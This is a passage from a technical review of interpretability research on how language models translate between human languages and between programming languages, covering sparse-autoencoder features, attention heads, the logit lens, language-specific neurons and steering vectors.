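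Hoang and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' feature sets by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The highest overlap was 0.40, which they found with the TopK SAE between continuing a sequence and labelling trigger words. These sets contain five and nine features, so four must be in both (4 / (5 + 9 − 4) = 0.40). With the Matryoshka SAE, word translation and labelling trigger words had an overlap of 0.36, or eight shared features. With the ReLU SAE, no pair exceeded 0.13. The researchers had also used another method to find sets of features for recalling which country a city is in, and those sets contained none of the features selected here.

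A small group of features seems to be active in several in-context tasks, at least in two of the SAE designs. It is less clear what these features do, because the selection rule doesn't require them to be inactive on other text. Some could respond to any prompt that is about to end in an answer. Such a feature would be important for code translation too, but it wouldn't explain how the model translates.

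The researchers also tested how each feature affects the model's output by removing it in different prompts, recording the change in the score of every possible next token, and comparing the directions of these changes. If removing a feature lowered only the score of "Apfel" in one prompt and only that of "Stuhl" in another, the two changes would be perpendicular. Removing a feature that always raised the scores of the same words would change the scores in the same direction each time.

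The analysis covered 239 selected features across all tasks and SAE designs, with each feature counted once for every task it served. Only three had effects that mostly pointed in one direction, and none of these came from word translation. Another three had effects confined to a few directions. For 74, the effects were spread over many directions or had no clear pattern, and the remaining 159 did not fit any category well enough to be classified.

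This is consistent with the steering results in Gemma 1 2B, where adding one fixed direction helped the model with many different words. As with function vectors, later layers can combine the direction with the current word. A translation feature should favour "Apfel" after "apple" and "Stuhl" after "chair", so one can't identify it by looking for a fixed list of tokens that it makes more likely. That method could work for a "write German" feature, and presumably for a "write Python" feature.

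### Features that mark useful examples

Some demonstrations help a model more than others, and its features may reflect the difference. Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, looked for features that are more active when a set of demonstrations works well. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on four classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and on writing sentences from given words. They also tested Llama on school mathematics problems, but they did not test either model on code translation.

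For each of 64 questions, they sampled 32 sets of demonstrations and compared every pair of sets. In classification, they measured how useful a set was by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong one. A feature's score is

S = average of (ΔU × ΔA) / standard deviation of ΔA

where ΔU is the difference in usefulness between two sets, and ΔA is the difference in the feature's average activation over the prompt. If the better set is ahead by 0.8 in usefulness and the feature is more active there by 0.4, the pair adds 0.32 to the sum. If the feature is *less* active there by 0.4, the pair subtracts 0.32. Comparing sets for the same question prevents hard and easy questions from distorting the score.

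Hao and colleagues kept the features with the highest positive and negative scores, 1,024 in Gemma and 4,096 in Llama, and used them to choose the best of several sampled sets of demonstrations for new questions. Average classification accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher in Gemma and 3.6 higher in Llama than when they chose sets by similarity across all SAE features. When they adapted the method to retrieve single demonstrations from a large pool, Llama solved 51.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 48.3% with the best competing method.

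These retrieval gains are weaker evidence for the role of individual features than they seem. In one test on Gemma with four demonstrations, retrieval based only on the selected features averaged 73.5% accuracy. Randomly chosen features averaged 72.1%, and even the features with scores closest to zero averaged 71.3%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from comparing examples by SAE features, regardless of which features the researchers used.

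There is also little sign of a general feature for "this is a good example". Any two of the four classification tasks shared only 4 to 11% of their selected features. Of the features selected for exactly two tasks, 44% had scores with opposite signs, meaning that higher activity went with better examples in one task and worse examples in the other. Features selected from three of the tasks still gave 76.7% accuracy on the fourth, compared with 77.3% for the fourth task's own features. But random features also did well, so this is weak evidence that the selected features are general.

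Hao and colleagues don't claim that any single feature causes a model to learn better from its prompt. The features they inspected mostly reflect the subject matter, such as technology news or opinions about a restaurant's desserts. Because they average each feature over the whole prompt, a high score doesn't show whether the feature fires on completed examples, as detection features do, or somewhere else.

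## How do models translate between human languages?

Translation between human languages is the closest well-studied task to code translation. In both, a model has to preserve the content of a text while writing it in another language. For human languages, researchers have partly separated how the model preserves the content from how it produces the other language.

### Separate heads for language and meaning

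Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that handle the target language and those that handle meaning in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They tested 20 translation directions, from English into ten other languages and back, with five translated sentences in each prompt. They averaged each head's output over intact prompts and patched it into prompts where the translations either had no consistent target language or didn't match the source sentences in meaning. They called heads that restored the target language "language heads" and heads that restored the meaning "translation heads".

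For each job, only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had much larger effects than the rest. They were largely the same heads in all 20 directions. The heads for the two jobs were mostly different. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for each job had an overlap of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either). This means about 23% of each group also belonged to the other, compared with about 5% for two random groups of that size.

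To test whether these heads are enough to produce a translation, the researchers gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence between "Q:" and "A:", with no instruction and no mention of a language. They added the average outputs of 1% of language heads and 1% of translation heads while the model wrote its answer. The model translated about as well as with a written instruction, but it translated poorly when they added the outputs of only one kind of head.

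They also switched off 1% of the heads of each kind in prompts that did contain the instruction. The damage depended on the direction:

| Direction | Without language heads | Without translation heads |
|---|---|---|
| From English | Quality collapses, and the model mixes several languages in one sentence | Quality falls gradually, and the model often repeats the source |
| Into English | Quality falls gradually, and the output stays in English | Quality collapses, but the output stays in English |

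Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to training mainly on English. The model writes English by default, so it needs the language heads mostly to write in other languages.

The translation heads' outputs also work across translation directions. When the researchers combined language vectors from one direction with translation vectors from another, quality stayed about the same, except for Wolof, which the model already writes badly. The top translation head's output had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 between most directions. The top language head's output was similar only when the target language was the same or closely related, as with Spanish and Portuguese. Under the logit lens, the French language vector favoured words like "Québec", and the Swahili one favoured "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors gave unrelated words in many scripts.

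This is good evidence that a model can combine a general signal for "translate" with a separate one for the target language. But every translation tested was to or from English, so the experiments don't show whether the same signal works from, say, French into Chinese.

The name "translation head" can also be misleading, because the head's vector is an average over many sentences and can't contain the meaning of any particular one. The vector makes the model preserve the meaning of the input, but that meaning has to reach the output some other way. Earlier work had found heads that link each output word to its source word, but Lasnier and colleagues did not find those heads among the ones they identified.

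In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 2 7B translates single words and sorted the important attention heads by what they attend to. Some attend to the source word, some to cues such as the name of the target language, and some to neighbouring tokens. Fewer than 5% of heads were important, and translation directions with the same source or target language shared over 60% of them.

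When Lasnier and colleagues applied their own method to this model, four of the top five heads from the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues were language heads. The head that study ranked first had almost no effect. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues compared each prompt with one in which "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language, which mainly removes information about the language. A head that seems important for translation may therefore only set the output language.

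### One vector for several target languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, asked whether a function vector from one direction also helps with others. They built separate vectors from demonstrations that translated single English words into French, German or Spanish. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, another small multilingual model. They then added each vector to prompts without demonstrations and tested 120 new words in ten target languages. Their measure was

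Δrank = rank without the vector − rank with the vector

where the rank is the position of the correct translation's first token among all possible next tokens. If the correct token moves from 900th place to 40th, Δrank is 860.

On average, the vectors improved the rank in all ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Languages with other scripts gained the most, partly because their words started at much lower ranks. The tokens that gained the most probability were mostly plausible translations in several languages, which suggests that the vectors do more than suppress English. But the gains could be very uneven. For "password", Llama's probability rose by 0.214 for the Spanish "contraseña" but by only 0.004 for the Czech "heslo".

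The top ten heads behind the vectors were also largely the same across translation directions. Gemma had eight in common, Llama seven and Tiny Aya six. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, the correct words fell in rank across languages, while scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two percentage points.

The way they selected heads helps explain why the vectors are so general. The method shuffles the answers in the demonstrations, but French answers remain French. A head that only signals "French" adds nothing that the shuffled prompt lacks, so the method favours heads that signal which words correspond, and these should resemble the translation heads. Such a vector can still carry some information about the language, since the English-to-French vector that Todd and colleagues found made GPT-J write French.

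The study covers only single words and models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. A better rank also doesn't mean a correct translation. A word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place has a large Δrank, but the model still won't produce it. Every vector came from translating out of English, so each could represent "switch from English to another language", like the sparse feature in Gemma 1 2B, rather than translation in general.

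### Word order, language and content

Setting the output language may itself involve more than one step. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether a model settles the word order of a translation separately from its language. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B translates "I saw the green car" into French and has already written "J'ai vu la". The next word should be the noun, "voiture". In a second prompt, the model translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective "rode" comes next. The researchers copied activations from the Dutch run into the French run, one layer at a time:

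| Layer copied | Most likely next word | What now follows the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| 14 to 16 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| 17 to 18 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

At layer 14, the copied activations already determine that an adjective comes next, but later layers still get the language and the content from the original prompt. The model determines the content last, which agrees with the masking experiments, where models needed access to the source sentence through later layers than they needed the demonstrations.

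The same order appeared in eight of nine combinations of three models and three sentence types. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer. However, the separate stage for word order is weak. On average, copying a layer raised the probability of a word that matched only the new word order by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing in the smallest model, mGPT.

In Llama 3, one head in layer 14 had a particularly strong influence on word order. Replacing its output with its average from another target language had little effect if both languages used the same word order. If the orders differed, the prediction shifted slightly towards the other language's word order, without a similar shift towards the language itself. Yet the head's average outputs were no more similar for languages with the same word order than for others, so a search for shared parts based only on similar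 activations would have missed this head.

### Features active in several languages

Shared heads don't show whether a model represents content the same way in different languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. They activated a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed that concept in the language of the question.

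The researchers tested this by changing the features in English, French and Chinese prompts. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language and leave the rest intact. They had to make the synonym features several times stronger than normal for the swap to work, so they may have found only part of the mechanism.

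To see how common such sharing is, they measured the overlap between the features active on a text and those active on its translation. This measure of overlap is called intersection over union. Here is a made-up example with five active features per text:

| Text | Active features |
|---|---|
| English sentence | small, cat, garden, English, start of text |
| Its French translation | small, cat, garden, French, start of text |
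| An unrelated French sentence | bank, loan, percentage, French, start of text |

The English sentence and its translation have four features in common out of six, an overlap of 0.67. The English sentence and the unrelated French one have one in common out of nine, or 0.11. The second comparison is needed because features like "start of text" can be active in any two texts.

For paragraphs on many subjects, the overlap in features between translations was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

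The overlap also increased with the length of the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025), a collection of preliminary results, considers two possible explanations. Longer texts might activate more features by accident or for reasons unrelated to meaning, or the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it processes the text.

The researchers compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, since the two are about equally long on average. The last sentences generally overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, but less when they were unrelated. Accidental activity should not produce these opposite changes, so the results favour the second explanation. If code behaves similarly, a Java loop and its Python version could overlap less on their own than inside longer programs.

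Some shared features represent grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also trained simple classifiers on these activations to detect properties such as plural number or past tense in up to 23 languages. For each property and language, they kept the 32 features that most influenced the classifier.

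Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers removed the features shared by at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered the accuracy to 64%. The overlap was similar in both models, although Llama 3 was trained mostly on English and Aya was designed for 23 languages.

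These tests measure what a classifier can read from the activations, and the model may not use the same features when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected its other properties. For some properties, changing one feature wasn't enough. They also had to set features to unusually high values, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a classifier had little effect on the translation.

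### A shared space or a detour through English

If the middle layers represent meaning in a shared form, that form could be English or neutral between languages. The best-known evidence that it is English comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One prompt contains four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", French for "flower".

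The researchers read each layer with the logit lens. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Then "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word "花" overtook it only in the last few layers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, English was more likely than Chinese from about layer 41 to layer 70. It looks as if the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese.

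Wendler and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, because the logit lens can favour an English word even if the activation contains nothing specifically English. In a made-up example with two dimensions, the first stands for the concept of a flower and the second for the language, with positive values for Chinese. The output vectors are (1, −0.5) for "flower" and (0.7, 0.7) for "花". The English word has the larger first number because it appeared with this concept far more often in the training data.

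| Activation | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only, (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.1 | "flower", 71% |
| Concept plus Chinese, (3, 2) | 2.0 | 3.5 | "花", 82% |

The percentages are calculated as if these were the only two candidates. The first activation is neutral between the languages, yet the logit lens shows English. Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2 similarly has an abstract concept space that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages.

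In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in two of the models it rarely did for words such as "the" and "of". For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages, to 71% in Gemma 2 27B.

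Their steering experiment doesn't depend on the logit lens. To make a model write a German sentence about animals, for example, they added a vector for the topic. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues reason that in a neutral space, a vector's source language should not matter. But English vectors might work better because the models are best at English and represent its sentences more accurately.

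Some of the evidence against a necessary role for English comes from models trained without it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of languages, including one with equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all. The scores were highest in the middle layers, whether or not the training mixture included English.

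However, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as English's share of the training text grew. Harrasse and colleagues also found late-layer features that help set the output language. When they replaced one language's features with another's, words in the new language ranked higher in the model's predictions, but getting the exact word right usually took further changes. The main models had at most 178 million parameters, though Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern across its layers.

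*Separating Syntax from Language* gives another reason to doubt that models literally translate through English. When Llama 3 translates the German for "red apple" into French, where the noun comes first, the logit lens favours the English word "apple" in the middle layers. If the model first composed the phrase in English, it would start with "red". In mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mixture of languages, the logit lens showed no English in the inner layers.

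How much English researchers find in a model's activations also depends on the method they use. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, gave more weight to the languages of the task. So did a method that compares activations with the typical activations for each language. The tuned lens isn't necessarily more accurate. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it could hide a real English stage. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can check any of these methods against a known answer.

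On balance, the evidence fits a space shared across languages, which leans towards English in models trained mostly on English. The results on word order and on models trained without English are harder to explain if models literally translate into English and back. Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku, finding that its middle layers used multilingual features but that English was the default output. The sharing is only partial, since *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) places language-specific features throughout the model, not just near the input and output.

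### What is different about code

A model that translates code might also have a default output language. StarCoder2 tends to write Python. If Python is its default, as English is in translation between human languages, switching off any language heads it has should damage translations into Python less than translations into Rust.

However, a content feature shared by two programming languages could cause errors if it is slightly too broad, because a program's meaning is exact. A French translation can be good even if its nuances differ a little from the original. But if a model represented Python's `//` and Java's `/` only as "integer division", it would lose the difference in how they round negative numbers and make the same mistake as GPT-4.

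Translating code also takes more than changing word order. The three parts of the Java header `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` are expressed together in Python as `range(10)`. Other constructs have no direct equivalent and require several lines. One misplaced bracket can stop a program from running, whereas a sentence with a misplaced adjective is usually still understandable. Experiments on the next word of a short phrase provide little evidence about how a model plans such changes.

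Finally, most programming keywords are English words. Java and Python both use `for`, `if`, `while`, `class` and `return`. Wendler and colleagues left out words that start like their English equivalents, and Schut and colleagues counted identically spelled words separately, because such words can't show which language a model is using. In code, much of the basic vocabulary has this problem. If the logit lens shows `for` in a middle layer, the word could be Java, Python or English. Researchers also disagree about which language would have the role in code that English has in translation between human languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence for English itself, C#, Go and Python.

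## What appears inside a model while it translates code?

Kargaran and colleagues asked whether a model relies on English, or on a particular programming language, when it translates code. They studied two 32-layer base models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained further, mainly on code, while Llama 3.1 is a general model.

The prompts had the same form as the Java-to-Python example described earlier. The fifth piece of code in each prompt came from GeeksforGeeks, a website with solutions to programming problems in several languages. The researchers used 581 pieces of code that exist in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, which gives 42 translation directions.

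The researchers applied the logit lens to each layer while the models translated code. They also compared the activations of equivalent programs and searched for neurons specific to one language, but in those tests the models processed code without translating it.

### English words before the right token

The logit lens applies the model's last step to an earlier layer:

scores = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) × W_U

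Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one token position, and LayerNorm rescales it. W_U is the matrix that normally converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Kargaran and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because the tuned lens might have hidden what they were looking for.

In one example, CodeLlama translates a Java `for` loop into Rust, which writes ranges with two dots, as in `0..10`. Before the dots appear, intermediate layers favour words such as `interval`, `range`, `until` and `ten`. These are English words, some of which also belong to Python, Go or Ruby, but none is a keyword in Java or Rust. The word `through` also appears at the same position as the dots. In English, "0 through 10" usually includes the 10, but the Rust range stops at 9, so these words match the meaning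 of the syntax only roughly.

To see how common this is, the researchers took the ten most likely tokens at every position and layer. They checked them against a list of English words and against the keywords and built-in names of 22 programming languages. (Rust was not among the seven languages they measured this way, so the loop is only an illustration.)

In the first half of the layers, neither English words nor programming keywords had any noticeable probability. The probabilities of both, and of the correct next token, began to rise sharply around layer 15. English words and keywords were ahead at first, but the correct token later overtook them, and their probability then declined. The correct token's probability rose gradually in CodeLlama, while in Llama 3.1 it rose slowly and then jumped in the last three layers.

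English words were the most prominent group, followed by the keywords of all the programming languages together. Among single languages, the output language came first, then C++ and C#. The input language had less influence. The output language's lead is expected at a position where the model is about to write in that language, regardless of how the model handles the source program.

### What these readings leave open

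The researchers supplied the correct token at each step, whatever the model had predicted. For example, translating the loop `for (int i = 3; i <= 20; i += 4)` into Python requires `range(3, 21, 4)`. If a model predicted 20 instead of 21, it would still receive 21 and continue from there. The models ranked the correct token first in the final layer, so they could predict the next token when given a correct translation up to that point. This doesn't show that they could have written the whole translation themselves.

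Many of these tokens are also predictable without the source program. Once a Python program introduces a variable, its name is likely to appear again, and an open bracket must be closed. Running the same analysis with an unrelated Java program in the prompt would show how much of the pattern comes from translation.

The word lists cause another problem, because many keywords are also English words. Kargaran and colleagues counted these words separately, but this count doesn't show which language the model is using. They would have preferred a dictionary that matches each keyword with its equivalents in other languages and in English, but some keywords have no equivalent.

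The lists also differ greatly in size. In a hypothetical vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 6,000 might be on the English list and 60 on the list for one programming language. Ten random tokens would then include at least one English word 87% of the time, but a keyword of that language only 2% of the time. This could explain why English words already ranked high in the early layers, where their probability was close to zero. C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword lists, which may partly explain their prominence. List size is a less convincing explanation for the sharp rise after layer 15, because random tokens would not normally receive much probability.

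Finally, the logit lens only reads activations. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions against treating the lens's readings as steps in the model's reasoning, because later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information the model does use may never appear as a top token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, adds that the readings are especially unreliable in early layers, because training never prepares those layers' activations to be read through the output matrix. The blank first half in Kargaran and colleagues' results is therefore weak evidence that the early layers contain nothing relevant.

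Causal tests such as activation patching can support these readings. For translation between human languages, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that both activation patching and the logit lens show an English default emerging in the middle layers. Kargaran and colleagues did not patch activations, so their readings for code lack this support.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

English words also appear in the middle layers when a model only reads Python. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models map different kinds of input, including human languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound, into one shared space where inputs with the same meaning lie close together. They expected this space to lean towards the language that dominates the training data, usually English. The name comes from a neuroscience theory of how the brain combines information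 from different senses.

Their evidence for code comes from Llama 2 and a collection of short Python programs. They first looked at 6,923 commas inside lists such as `[1.0, 2.0,`. An English speaker would continue such a list with "and", and in the middle layers "and" had a higher probability than the token that actually came next, though this reversed in the final layers. "And" also had a higher probability than "or" and "not", but some of that difference might be because "and" is a more common word.

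They then examined 540 function arguments. Python's documentation calls the arguments of `range` something like start, end and step, but a programmer writes values, as in `range(3, 21, 4)`. Just before an argument, the early and middle layers were closer to its name than to the value in the program. The last layers were closer to the value.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether such English words can affect the output. They took 159 calls with a single argument, such as `range(10)`, and tried to make Llama 2 write the two-argument form, `range(0, 10)`. They added the output vector of "start" minus that of "end" at the opening bracket in layer 17. A strong enough addition changed up to 67% of the calls as intended. Both forms correctly translate the Java loop that counts from 0 to 9, so the change affected how the model wrote the range and not what the program did.

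So Llama 2 can respond to a direction defined by English words while it writes Python. The experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on this direction, and it covers only one function. The prompts contained no Java, yet English words still appeared in the middle layers. Kargaran and colleagues may therefore have seen something these models do whenever they write code, rather than a step in translating it.

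### How similar equivalent programs look

To compare programming languages with each other, Kargaran and colleagues had the models read the same programs in different languages. For each program and layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens, with more weight on later ones, and calculated the cosine similarity between every program in one language and every program in the other. Here is an invented case with three programs:

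| | C# program 1 | C# program 2 | C# program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java program 1 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Java program 2 | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.85 |
| Java program 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.88** |

Each number in bold is the similarity between a program and its own translation. A pair counts as aligned if its number is higher than all others in the same row and column. The first pair is aligned, because 0.90 is higher than 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.40. The second is not, because Java program 2 is more similar to C# program 3 (0.85) than to its own translation (0.80). The third is aligned. The alignment score is the share of pairs that are aligned, here 2/3, or 0.67.

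C# had the best overall scores in both models, with Java and the other C-like languages only slightly behind. Python aligned less well with the others. JavaScript was the best match for both Python and PHP, so no single language is closest to all the rest. Llama 3.1 scored higher than CodeLlama for every language pair, even though CodeLlama is specialized for code.

Apart from a dip near the input, the scores rose until just before the final layer, where they averaged about 0.9. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the overlap in features between human languages was highest in the middle layers. The type of data may explain the difference. GeeksforGeeks solutions to the same problem use the same variable names, so a model could match a Java program with its C# version by names such as `maxSum` alone. Shared names would be especially helpful near the output, where the model is preparing to write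 them.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) replaced names in programs with random strings to test their effect within one language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the original and renamed programs were most similar in roughly layers 8 to 15, so those layers depend less on names. They did not compare renamed programs across languages, which would be necessary to check the effect of names on the alignment score.

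Kargaran and colleagues suggest that English or a central programming language could be an intermediate step in translating code. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) reports that, in translations from Python, an intermediate language generally worked better the closer it was to the target. A language that was central for every task should instead be a good intermediate whatever the target. Like the translations through Go described earlier, the Python result doesn't rule out a central language in the activations, but it gives no reason to expect one language to be the best intermediate for every target.

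### Neurons specific to one programming language

A neuron that is active on Python and almost nothing else might help the model read or write Python. To find such neurons, Kargaran and colleagues used an entropy test other researchers developed for human languages. They fed each model ordinary code in 11 programming languages and English text from Wikipedia, then recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero.

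Suppose a neuron is active on 72% of Python tokens, 4% of Java tokens and 4% of Rust tokens. Dividing each number by their sum, 80%, gives shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The test then calculates the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

This neuron has an entropy of 0.39, using natural logarithms. If it were equally active on all three languages, each share would be 1/3 and the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three languages. A low value therefore means the neuron is active mainly on one or two languages.

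The researchers kept neurons in the lowest 1% of entropies that were also active on more than about 53% of tokens in at least one language (55% in Llama 3.1). To make the languages comparable, they selected the same number of neurons for each, about 400 at the default settings. A neuron could be selected for several languages.

The researchers then switched off the neurons for one language and measured the change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Switching off Python neurons should raise the perplexity on Python without changing it on other languages.

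This worked for most languages in Llama 3.1, and the gap between the target language and the others usually grew as the researchers switched off more neurons. The gap was much less clear for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. C# and Java had the highest alignment scores, which suggests that the neurons selected for them also serve other languages.

In CodeLlama, the method failed for nearly every programming language. The changes were small, and switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed other languages more than the target. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that long training on code made the programming languages share more neurons, but they did not test this. English was the only language with clearly separate neurons, which is the opposite of what researchers usually find in work on human languages. In that work, neurons for a language such as French are easy to isolate, but those for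 English are hard to isolate without harming other languages.

Most of the selected neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Those specific to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model finalizes its next-token prediction. Llama 3.1 had more of these late neurons than CodeLlama, which may be why switching off one language's neurons had a more specific effect in Llama 3.1.

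### Testing the neurons by writing programs

Perplexity on existing code is a limited test. It averages over all the tokens, so it can hardly change when a single wrong operator breaks a program, and it can rise because predictions got slightly worse everywhere, even if no program breaks. The test also includes no source program to translate, so a neuron that only helps carry loop bounds from Java to Python might have no effect on the result.

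Yin and colleagues repeated the entropy test on Llama 3.1 8B with five languages. They then had the model write programs from descriptions and tested whether the programs worked. The results did not support the neurons' language labels. Switching off the Java neurons raised the success rate on Java, and the same happened with JavaScript. Switching off the Python neurons lowered the success rate more on JavaScript (from 40.9% to 26.0%) than on Python (from 46.3% to 42.8%).

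They therefore proposed a different score for each neuron and language:

score = average of |a| × |∂L/∂a|

Here a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's prediction error on a piece of code. The second factor measures how strongly a small change in the activation would affect the error. A neuron that is very active on Python but doesn't affect the predictions scores zero, although the entropy test might select it. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

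The table gives the share of problems that Llama solved in at least one of three attempts, before and after the researchers switched off the neurons for the language in question:

| Language | All neurons on | Off, by entropy | Off, by the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6% | 45.9% | 6.7% |
| Java | 49.4% | 51.5% | 27.4% |
| Python | 46.3% | 42.8% | 7.9% |
| Go | 34.8% | 33.9% | 4.3% |
| JavaScript | 40.9% | 47.1% | 23.2% |

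The neurons found with the new score evidently matter more. Removing only 315 of them was enough to impair performance on Go, and it barely affected Python. Removing random sets of the same size usually did less damage, but the damage was not always small. Removing as many random neurons as there were C++ neurons reduced success on C++ to 31.1%.

These results weaken the conclusion that Java neurons can't be isolated in Llama 3.1. Switching off the neurons that Yin and colleagues found harmed Java far more than the other four languages. However, those four did not include C#, which is one of the languages closest to Java and may well share these neurons.

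Even the better method separates some languages poorly. Switching off Llama's Python neurons reduced its success on JavaScript to 9.2%, almost as low as on Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that specialises in code, the same test barely affected JavaScript. A neuron's label therefore depends on the method, the model and the languages compared. Neurons that Python shares with a language outside the test, such as Rust, would still count as Python neurons.

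None of this shows which neurons are specific to translation. Writing Python from an English description and translating Java into Python both require Python syntax, so Python neurons probably matter for both. But only translation requires the model to preserve what an existing program does.

### Changing activations during translation

Some researchers have intervened on a model while it translates code, mostly by adding a vector that sets the output language. No published study appears to have switched off individual neurons, attention heads or features during code translation and then run the translated code against tests.

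In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to find vectors for JavaScript. They then asked the models to restate Python programs and added the vectors to the models' layers as they wrote. The models restated the programs in JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers ran 15 randomly chosen programs with the top rating. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the last one did so after the researchers removed an extra curly bracket. This shows that steering models this way can produce working translations, but not how often it does, because the researchers ran only programs with the top rating.

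Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, also left out the instruction. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 19 over solutions to LeetCode problems, separately for Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. They then gave the model only a program in one language and added the average for another. An AI judge rated the translations between all four languages as good, but Chytas and Singh did not report running the translated programs.

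This result is surprising because the added vector is only an average of code in the target language, with no pairs of equivalent programs and no request to translate. For human languages, Lasnier and colleagues also had to add a signal to preserve the meaning. Beaglehole and colleagues' instruction to restate the program could supply that second signal, but Chytas and Singh's prompts had no instruction. Perhaps a block of code is enough to make the model continue with the same program. The judge may also have been too lenient, or the model may have recognised well-known LeetCode problems and solved them from scratch. Having the model translate unpublished programs and running the outputs on tests would help to separate these explanations.

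*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that simple activation vectors can change the language in which three code models write new programs, sometimes against the prompt's instructions. Strong vectors made the output worse. Like the findings on the "Python" heads in Llama, this is evidence about how models choose a language, not about how they keep a program's behavior the same when translating it.

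Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the content itself in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They gave each of four models one example program in one language, followed by some fixed text. They saved the internal state that the fixed text's positions make available to later tokens, and inserted it into a second prompt that named a different programming language but had no example. The models wrote correct programs in the new language.

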